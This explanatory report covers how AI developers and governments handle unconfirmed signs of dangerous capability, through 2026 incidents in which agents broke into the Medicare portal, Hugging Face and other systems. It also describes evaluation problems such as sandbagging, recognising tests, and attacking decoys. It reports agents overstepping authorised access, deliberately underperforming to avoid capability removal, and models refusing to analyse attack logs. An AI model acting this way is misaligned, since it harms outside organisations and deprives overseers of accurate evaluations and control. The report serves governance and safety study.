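# Acting on unconfirmed signs of dangerous AI capability or misbehaviour

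## What is an unconfirmed detection, and what decisions does it force?

An unconfirmed detection is a sign, not yet confirmed by further tests or investigation, that an AI model can do something dangerous or has done something its developer or user did not authorise. A sign can appear in a minute, but checking whether it is real can take weeks. In the meantime, the developer has to decide whether to keep the model running and whether to tell anyone. This problem has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

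Health authorities have long had to work with reports that have not been confirmed. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, a study of disease warning in Ethiopia, follows the World Health Organization (WHO) in using "signal" to mean information, such as a rumour, that has been reported but not verified. Health authorities also have written criteria, called case definitions, for separating suspected cases from confirmed ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from public health because health agencies have had to act on data that arrived late, incomplete and distorted by media attention, and because decisions about AI also "cannot wait for perfect data".

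### Where the signs come from

Some signs come from capability tests, in which developers and outside evaluators score a model on tasks in areas such as virology or hacking. Many developers also set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which they must add stronger safeguards. A score close to the threshold is a detection, though it is still unclear what the score means outside the test.

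*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are usually monitored once they are running. Fast automated filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs search for what both missed. Someone then has to triage the alerts by ruling out the false ones and ranking the rest by severity.

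A single alert may reveal very little. On 19 July 2026, a security tool at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, picked up unusual requests associated with an internal research system. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing at that point connected the requests with a break-in announced three days earlier by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That announcement was a different kind of sign, a complaint from a victim. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face had detected an attack by an AI agent but did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI had not noticed that the source of the attack was on its own machines.

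People outside the monitoring system may find a good share of problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that humans rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of them. The analysis covered service incidents in general, so the share for dangerous behaviour could be quite different. Some signs are also found well after they occur. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed past runs and found that an agent had entered an Australian Medicare data portal almost two months earlier.

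### What a model can do and what it did

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses the phrase "capabilities of concern" and gives as examples offensive hacking, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Misbehaviour is an action that the developer or user did not authorise, such as entering an outside computer system.

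The distinction between dangerous capability and misbehaviour has a parallel in safety engineering. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) separates hazards, which are conditions of a system, from incidents, which are events. A dangerous capability is a hazard, and it can exist in a model for months without an incident. Misbehaviour is an event. It is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and what Wei and Heim call a harm event if it did.

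People confirm signs of dangerous capability and signs of misbehaviour in different ways. Confirmation is the point at which an agreed test or investigation settles whether the sign was real. For misbehaviour, investigators look back at logs and the victim's records. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and its investigators had separately found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Once the two companies compared their records, coincidence was an unlikely explanation for the matches.

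A suspected capability is rarely confirmed at a single moment. The claim that a model can help someone build a weapon is a prediction about conditions that nobody has fully tried, such as a better prompt, more computing time, or a user with some training. A high test score may only show that the test was easier than the real task or that the answers had leaked into the training data, while a low score may only show that the testers did not try very hard. A developer can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but has no equally direct way to prove that it is unable. Confirmation therefore depends on people agreeing beforehand which test will count.

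The two kinds of evidence overlap, because confirmed misbehaviour can settle a question about capability. An agent that has broken into a company's servers is clearly capable of doing so. However, evidence of capability does not establish misbehaviour, since a model that could break into servers may never have tried.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a detection that turns out to be wrong. A missed detection is a real danger that the test or observer failed to flag. How often each happens depends on three quantities, which can be defined with one made-up example.

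Suppose a monitor checks the records of 1,000 agent runs, and in 10 of them the agent entered a system without permission. The base rate, or how common the danger is before anyone sees a test result, is 1%. The monitor flags 9 of those 10 runs, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. The tenth is a missed detection. It clears 891 of the 990 harmless runs, so its specificity, the share of harmless runs it clears, is also 90%. The other 99 are false alarms.

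This monitor has raised 108 alerts, of which 9, or one in twelve, are real. If 200 of the 1,000 runs had involved a break-in, it would have raised 260 alerts at the same error rates, and 180 of them (69%) would have been real. So the chance that an alert is real depends heavily on the base rate, which is usually a guess for new kinds of AI danger. Developers can make a monitor more sensitive, but this ordinarily produces more false alarms, and Sidhu and colleagues expect the balance to become harder to keep as AI systems and their monitors grow.

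### Three decisions inside the word "act"

When people ask whether a developer should have acted on a sign, they may be asking whether it should have contained the model, notified someone privately, or told the public.

Containment covers steps such as stopping a test, cutting a model's network access, delaying a release, or locking away its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can take these steps alone and can undo most of them. If the sign was false, the developer has lost time and perhaps money. A private notice goes to a victim, a regulator or another developer. The sender cannot take it back, but the recipient can check it against records the sender does not have, and may need it to change passwords or fix a vulnerability. A public statement reaches customers, investors and attackers at once. A later correction may not reach the same people, and a statement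 that comes too early can reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

Containment can involve several steps, and because some are more disruptive than others, they can require different amounts of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert. On 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face after finding the credentials and blocked that evaluation entirely, based on what it describes as preliminary findings. It made a public statement on 21 July, but did not take the most disruptive step, halting all training and use of the main model involved, until 25 July. Hugging Face acted in a different order, telling the public that it had been attacked before it could name the attacker.

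The Frontier Model Forum uses slightly different categories. Its brief distinguishes incident response, the real-time work of containing and repairing; incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria; and information sharing, a continuing and mostly voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting and information sharing are both private notice in the sense used here, and they differ in whether a rule compels the notice. The brief has no separate category for telling the public, although a public announcement may be the only notice a victim's customers ever get.

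### Who is involved

The developer sees most signs first because it has the model and the logs, but it also has the most to lose from announcing them. Outside evaluators test or review a model with the developer's cooperation, as METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, did when they reviewed the models' behaviour in the July incident. Their independence has some value, but they can examine only what they get access to.

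The law defines which events developers must report to a regulator. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and New York has adopted the same definition. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries seldom both help the industry learn and hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering what they know.

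Affected third parties are those whose systems, products or people the model may have harmed. They include Hugging Face and JFrog. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in JFrog's software that only JFrog could fix for all its customers. Other governments become involved when a model enters systems in another country, whose regulators may have little power over the developer.

### Suspicion, analysis or stages

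People in this debate disagree about how much developers should know before they have to disclose that a model may be dangerous, though nobody argues that developers should keep dangerous models secret.

Some researchers want developers to report suspected dangers before any harm occurs. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) object that the EU AI Act and the California law mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The clearest exception they find is a Californian clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. They would escalate before harm when three conditions all hold: the time for intervening is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody intervenes, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They cite as a precedent the International Health Regulations, which require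 a country to notify WHO of even one case of smallpox or SARS. South Korea's guidance for its financial sector comes close to this view. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report there, although the survey found no binding duty anywhere to report a near miss.

Reporting before harm differs from reporting before confirmation, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other. A developer may be certain that its model gave a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent but have no idea whether the stranger used them. With a worrying test score, the danger itself is in doubt. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers a third case. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*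 (2025), signatories must report when they reasonably suspect that a model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so the disruption must have happened but its cause can still be uncertain.

A second camp, represented by the Frontier Model Forum, wants time for analysis first. In a brief, the Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports, and that overly broad duties will make serious cases hard to find among the rest. It would leave false positives and early signals to voluntary channels. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, so its position calls for some caution. Still, its concern about volume is sound, since a regulator that received every alert from the hypothetical monitor above would get eleven false alerts for each real one.

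A third camp proposes reporting in stages. The EU Code already works this way for serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a first report is due within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template at first requires only a description of what went wrong and its likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. They also mention having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, so that early reports can be honest.

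Staging largely addresses the Forum's complaint about root causes, since the first notice does not have to identify one. It does less to address volume, and it does not settle what should trigger the first notice. If the trigger is confirmed harm, the regulator still hears nothing during the weeks the developer spends finding out whether harm occurred.

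## What happened in 2026 when developers and governments waited for certainty?

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that models they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computer systems or misused their websites. These incidents give some idea of how long people stay silent when they want to confirm the facts first. The best documented is an intrusion into an Australian government website, because the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

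### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, ran an online portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The timeline below relies mainly on Information Age's account of the released documents, and takes its last two dates from Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026). Dates are in Australian time, so the intrusion is listed as 19 June, although it was still 18 June in the United States.

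| Date | Event | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep | 35.5 hours |
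| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real | 3 days |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 1 day |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | About 4 days |
| 22 September | OpenAI and officials hold a technical briefing | About 3 days |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 2 days |

Ninety-seven days passed between the break-in and the public announcement. For up to 54 of them, until OpenAI reviewed its past runs, apparently nobody knew about the break-in. That part of the delay was a failure of detection, and better reporting rules would not have shortened it. Albanese said an inquiry would look into why Australian security agencies had missed the break-in.

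OpenAI chose to wait another 29 days before notifying Services Australia. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. Because it had investigated, OpenAI could tell Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. A notice in August might have had to leave that question open, and a company would understandably rather not send a government such a message.

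The flaw stayed open while OpenAI investigated. Services Australia's staff could still confirm it on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in and 34 days after OpenAI made its internal record. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. OpenAI could have warned the agency about the flaw without a full account of what its agent had done, and the agency could have begun examining its own systems while OpenAI continued investigating.

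Services Australia then did its own checks to confirm the flaw. Its security operations centre works around the clock, but staff did not notice the email, which arrived on a Thursday, until Friday afternoon. They started testing the flaw on Monday. That day the chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives in the agency "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability, and staff were already repairing and hardening the system before they had finished checking. The agency was therefore willing to contain the problem on suspicion alone, but it told people outside its technology staff only after it had confirmed the flaw. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

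The staff had confirmed the less important part of the message, that the portal had a flaw. Testing the portal could not establish what an AI agent had done with the flaw in June, and OpenAI had already written that its model had used it to read files on the server. OpenAI encouraged this confusion by presenting the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sending it to an inbox for public tip-offs, but it offered a briefing and supporting evidence in the same email. The briefing took place twelve days later. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

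The two checks ran one after the other, so their delays added up. If OpenAI had sent a short notice on 12 August and Services Australia had still taken five days to find the email and confirm the flaw, the agency would have known about it by 17 August, while OpenAI was still working out what its agent had read.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that an email to a generic address was an unacceptable way to notify a government. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in its post *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In the post, as quoted by Smalley and Greig, the company conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner" and should have kept Australian agencies informed as it learned more. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to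 parliament means for your business* lists immediate incident reporting among the changes he outlined at the inquiry.

Even if OpenAI had given notice faster, it would still have decided which events to report. Its agents had also entered websites of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. In a fourth case, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI judged that this case fell below its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may be a fair reading of the logs, but the institute could judge better than OpenAI what counted as normal access to its own site.

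### Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least seven weeks before the company connected its models with the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission to do either. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, after which the evaluations resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

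The people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI attributes this to limited understanding at the time, and concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight partly excuses the response to the first sighting, since staff who review thousands of agent runs will see plenty of odd behaviour that turns out not to matter. It is a weaker excuse for the restart in July, because by then there had been two warnings and an outage, and the staff repaired the service without establishing why the agents had been behaving that way.

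There is little outside evidence about who knew what in May and June, and OpenAI remains the main source. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI had set 7 to 13 July as the period in scope. The investigators could describe how about 1,200 agents behaved in that week.

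Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder notes in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face still went public on 16 July.

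Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI "waited" until five days after that announcement to confirm its role, but by OpenAI's own timeline, it did not know of its role for the first four of those days. OpenAI (2026) published a statement a day after making the connection, and gave helping defenders as a reason for releasing preliminary findings that were still missing a good deal. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. It published the full technical report on 26 August.

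In July, OpenAI did for Hugging Face what it later said it should have done for Australia. When it published the full report on Hugging Face, it had had the Medicare intrusion on record for at least two weeks, and it did not write to Services Australia for another two weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and was looking for the culprit, while Services Australia had noticed nothing.

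### RubyGems, Gemini and the visa forms

RubyGems is a public repository of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced "a major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages and said that the team had paused new sign-ups. The maintainers had been working on the problem for only hours at that point. In September, three outside researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, concluded that a group of OpenAI agents was very likely behind the attack.

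Willison (2026) sets out the researchers' evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The agents had also sought files similar to those targeted in an earlier incident on disused wikis, which OpenAI had confirmed was the work of its agents. Willison finds this last point the most convincing, though it is still circumstantial. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that on 15 September OpenAI was investigating the researchers' report.

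The researchers also reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of any involvement. Willison sees two explanations, both bad: either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose to say nothing. The Medicare case suggests a third, that OpenAI suspected it was involved but was waiting to be sure before saying so, although there is no direct evidence of this. The maintainers had to work without information that OpenAI may have been able to give them. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems patched more than two months later, and in September it was still unclear whether any of the attempts had worked.

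Uncertainty about the facts played a smaller part in the case of Google's Gemini. In May the model entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for developers. Irregular blamed human oversight in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents*, saying that the name of a fictional company in the exercise matched a real internet domain. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular said it had told all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, about seven weeks later. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own.

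Google did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google explained that it did not regard the episode as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It called the episode a case of mistaken identity and said the model had stopped once it realised the companies were real. Google also said there was no damage and that it had told the three companies about the episode, though Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives no date for that notice.

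If all of this is right, the companies got the information they most needed, and the case for a public statement was weaker than in the Medicare incident. But misalignment is a poor test for disclosure, because it depends on what the model was trying to do, and only the developer has the records to judge that. It is much easier to establish whether a model entered someone else's system without permission, and the system's owner can help.

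Anthropic took a broader view of what to publish. On 9 October it released *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers cases where its Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The forms included 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and adds that the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. A model had also sent the Philadelphia authorities a fabricated report of a homicide.

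Anthropic wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact, that it had notified each agency and that it had briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was a reasonable compromise between private and public notice, but it made the account harder for outsiders to check. The gap between the first form in May and the 19 in August is also troubling, because Anthropic might have prevented the rest if it had spotted the first one promptly.

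### How the delays compare

The table counts each delay from the event itself. Where only the month is public, it gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When others heard | What was still unknown then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September (83 days); the public on 24 September (97 days) | On 10 September, the government did not know what the agent had done |
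| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | The public on 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) | On 16 July, whose model it was; on 21 July, the full list of affected services |
| RubyGems | By 12 May | RubyGems, on 12 May | The public on 12 May; OpenAI's suspected role by 12 September (123 days) | Whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, and whether they had obtained keys |
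| Gemini | May | Irregular, which told developers in late July | The public on 18 September (110 to 140 days) | Little about the event; Google disputed that it was misalignment |
| Visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, by 9 October | Agencies by 9 October; the public on 9 October (39 to 69 days after the August forms) | Whether there were more cases, since Anthropic listed only those found so far |

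The two quickest public warnings came from Hugging Face and RubyGems, the organisations under attack, before either knew who was responsible. They had users to protect, and they had less to lose from giving a warning than a developer does from admitting that its own model was the attacker. In the other three incidents, the developer or its contractor was in a position to know first, and the public had to wait weeks or months to find out.

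A desire for certainty explains only part of that wait. In the Medicare case, it accounts for at least 29 of the 97 days, plus some of the time Services Australia spent on validation. OpenAI made its own public statement about Hugging Face one day after making the connection, so a stricter deadline for outside notice would have made almost no difference there. An internal rule requiring unexplained agent behaviour to be reported to senior staff in May or June might have prevented the attack.

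These five incidents are also a skewed sample, because all of them became public. Outside researchers uncovered OpenAI's suspected part in one, and a newspaper forced the disclosure of another. There is no good answer to Willison's question about how many more remain undiscovered. The delays in those cases are, by definition, longer so far.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa forms by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, and called this "not optional". President Trump had created the task force days earlier. On a plain reading, the demand would cover Gemini's entry into the three companies, whatever Google thought of the model's intentions. It is less clear what "immediately" would have meant for OpenAI in August, when it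 had a record of the Medicare intrusion but had not finished investigating it.

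## How far can a first sign of dangerous capability be trusted?

The incidents above mostly involved things models had done, which investigators could check against logs. The first sign of a dangerous capability is usually a test score, which can be too high or too low for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### Why a score can be too high

A model may score well on a test by remembering the solutions instead of working them out, if they were online when its developer collected the training data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's new model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was concerned about this kind of contamination and built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all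 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Leaked answers may not explain the whole 61-point gap, because the newer flaws may also have been harder. Astra's perfect score on the original test probably overstated its ability, but the model was still dangerous. While working on the second version, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

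Grading can also go wrong, because automated graders often check whether a model got the right result and ignore how it got there. Such a grader would count a stolen answer as a solved task. The score would then overstate the skill being tested, although the theft would be evidence of a different and perhaps more worrying skill. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on another hacking test, ExploitGym. OpenAI later added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the systems around the test instead of doing the task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of these tests, which OpenAI ran without the usual safeguards.

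Many hacking tests are also unlike real attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver has to break into a small, self-contained system and find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, moved away from such exercises because they are too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. A model could do well on them and still fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion. The Institute now builds "cyber ranges", which are whole simulated networks.

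### Why a score can be too low

A model may score badly because testers gave it poor tools or made grading mistakes. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce published research from its code and data. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, one of the benchmark's creators, then reported that the model scored 78% when run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Correcting some grading mistakes raised the score to 95%. A developer with a capability threshold at 50% would have judged the model to be below it on the first result.

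Difficulty ratings can mislead testers too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated Easy, 15% of those rated Medium and 17% of those rated Hard. A tester who saw the poor result on the Easy challenges and skipped the rest would have wrongly assumed that the model couldn't solve any of the Hard ones.

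Testers can also miss a problem by chance. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, or about 8%. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The same arithmetic applies to dangerous capabilities as to misbehaviour. If a model succeeded at a dangerous task at the same rate, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

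Testers may also have examined an early version of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an earlier range built by the Institute. The older version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that could be due to luck. However, the newer version was also the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

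Most awkwardly, a model may perform differently because it recognises the test. In 2024 Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document stating that high scores would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Models now often recognise tests. In 2025 Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily hold back, but testers can no longer assume that it behaves as it would elsewhere.

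Very clean results are hard to interpret. Astra never went after the decoys that GPT-5.6 Sol had pursued, and OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found the model going beyond what it was authorised to do. (A supply chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on.) Astra may have recognised the decoys, or the independent tests may have included temptations that OpenAI's did not.

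### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a network without a planted route.

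Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five-hour figure in the headline comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

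Luck does not plausibly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve straight successes. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so Astra's true success rate on this range is probably higher than 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the Institute's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

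The test doesn't show whether either model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a real company's live network. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network or responding. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given real defenders a fair amount of time to notice it.

The Institute also made a mistake in setting up the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold inside. This matters for the rating that OpenAI had given both models. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

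- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems, without human help; or
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

The Institute believes its results support the rating, particularly the second condition. But the setup error gave away part of the first step, breaking in. OpenAI's own tests partly fill this gap. In one, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web file, and attackers often gain their first access in a similar way. Together, the two sets of tests make the rating credible, although the evidence on breaking in comes mainly from OpenAI.

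Other conditions may have made the test harder or less representative. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to get through. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do.

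The Institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do in the range, but they could achieve less against the network of a company with an alert security team. The National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away, which seems sensible because real attackers often get a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

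### How long confirmation takes

No agreed reference test exists for any of these dangers, so in practice confirmation means collecting different kinds of evidence until few people still doubt the result. This is easiest for hacking, because another expert can run the attack and see whether it works. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, after building the new version of ExploitBench and asking experts to try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system.

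Outside confirmation took longer. The Institute's report came out 116 days after OpenAI's first announcement, when OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra. The Institute tested the newer model before its release, from 10 to 13 November, but published the results two weeks after the launch. Good tests also take a long time to make. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the two Astra models solved it the first time the Institute used it. OpenAI released new models more often than every five months, with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

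Biological risk is much harder to confirm, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. Developers start with question sets and have experts review the model's answers. Controlled studies, in which some people have the model's help and others do not, provide more convincing evidence. The largest laboratory study of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants tried laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from genetic material.

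In eight weeks of laboratory work with 153 people, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so it remained unclear whether AI help reduced the chance of success by as much as a quarter or more than doubled it.

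The trial had also tested models that were old by the time its results appeared, about six months after it ended in August 2025. Capabilities can change a lot in that time. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Hacking is a different skill from biology, but Anthropic has described the same problem with biological tests. When it revised its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but could not support a strong argument that it was high either. Longer studies had not resolved this, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

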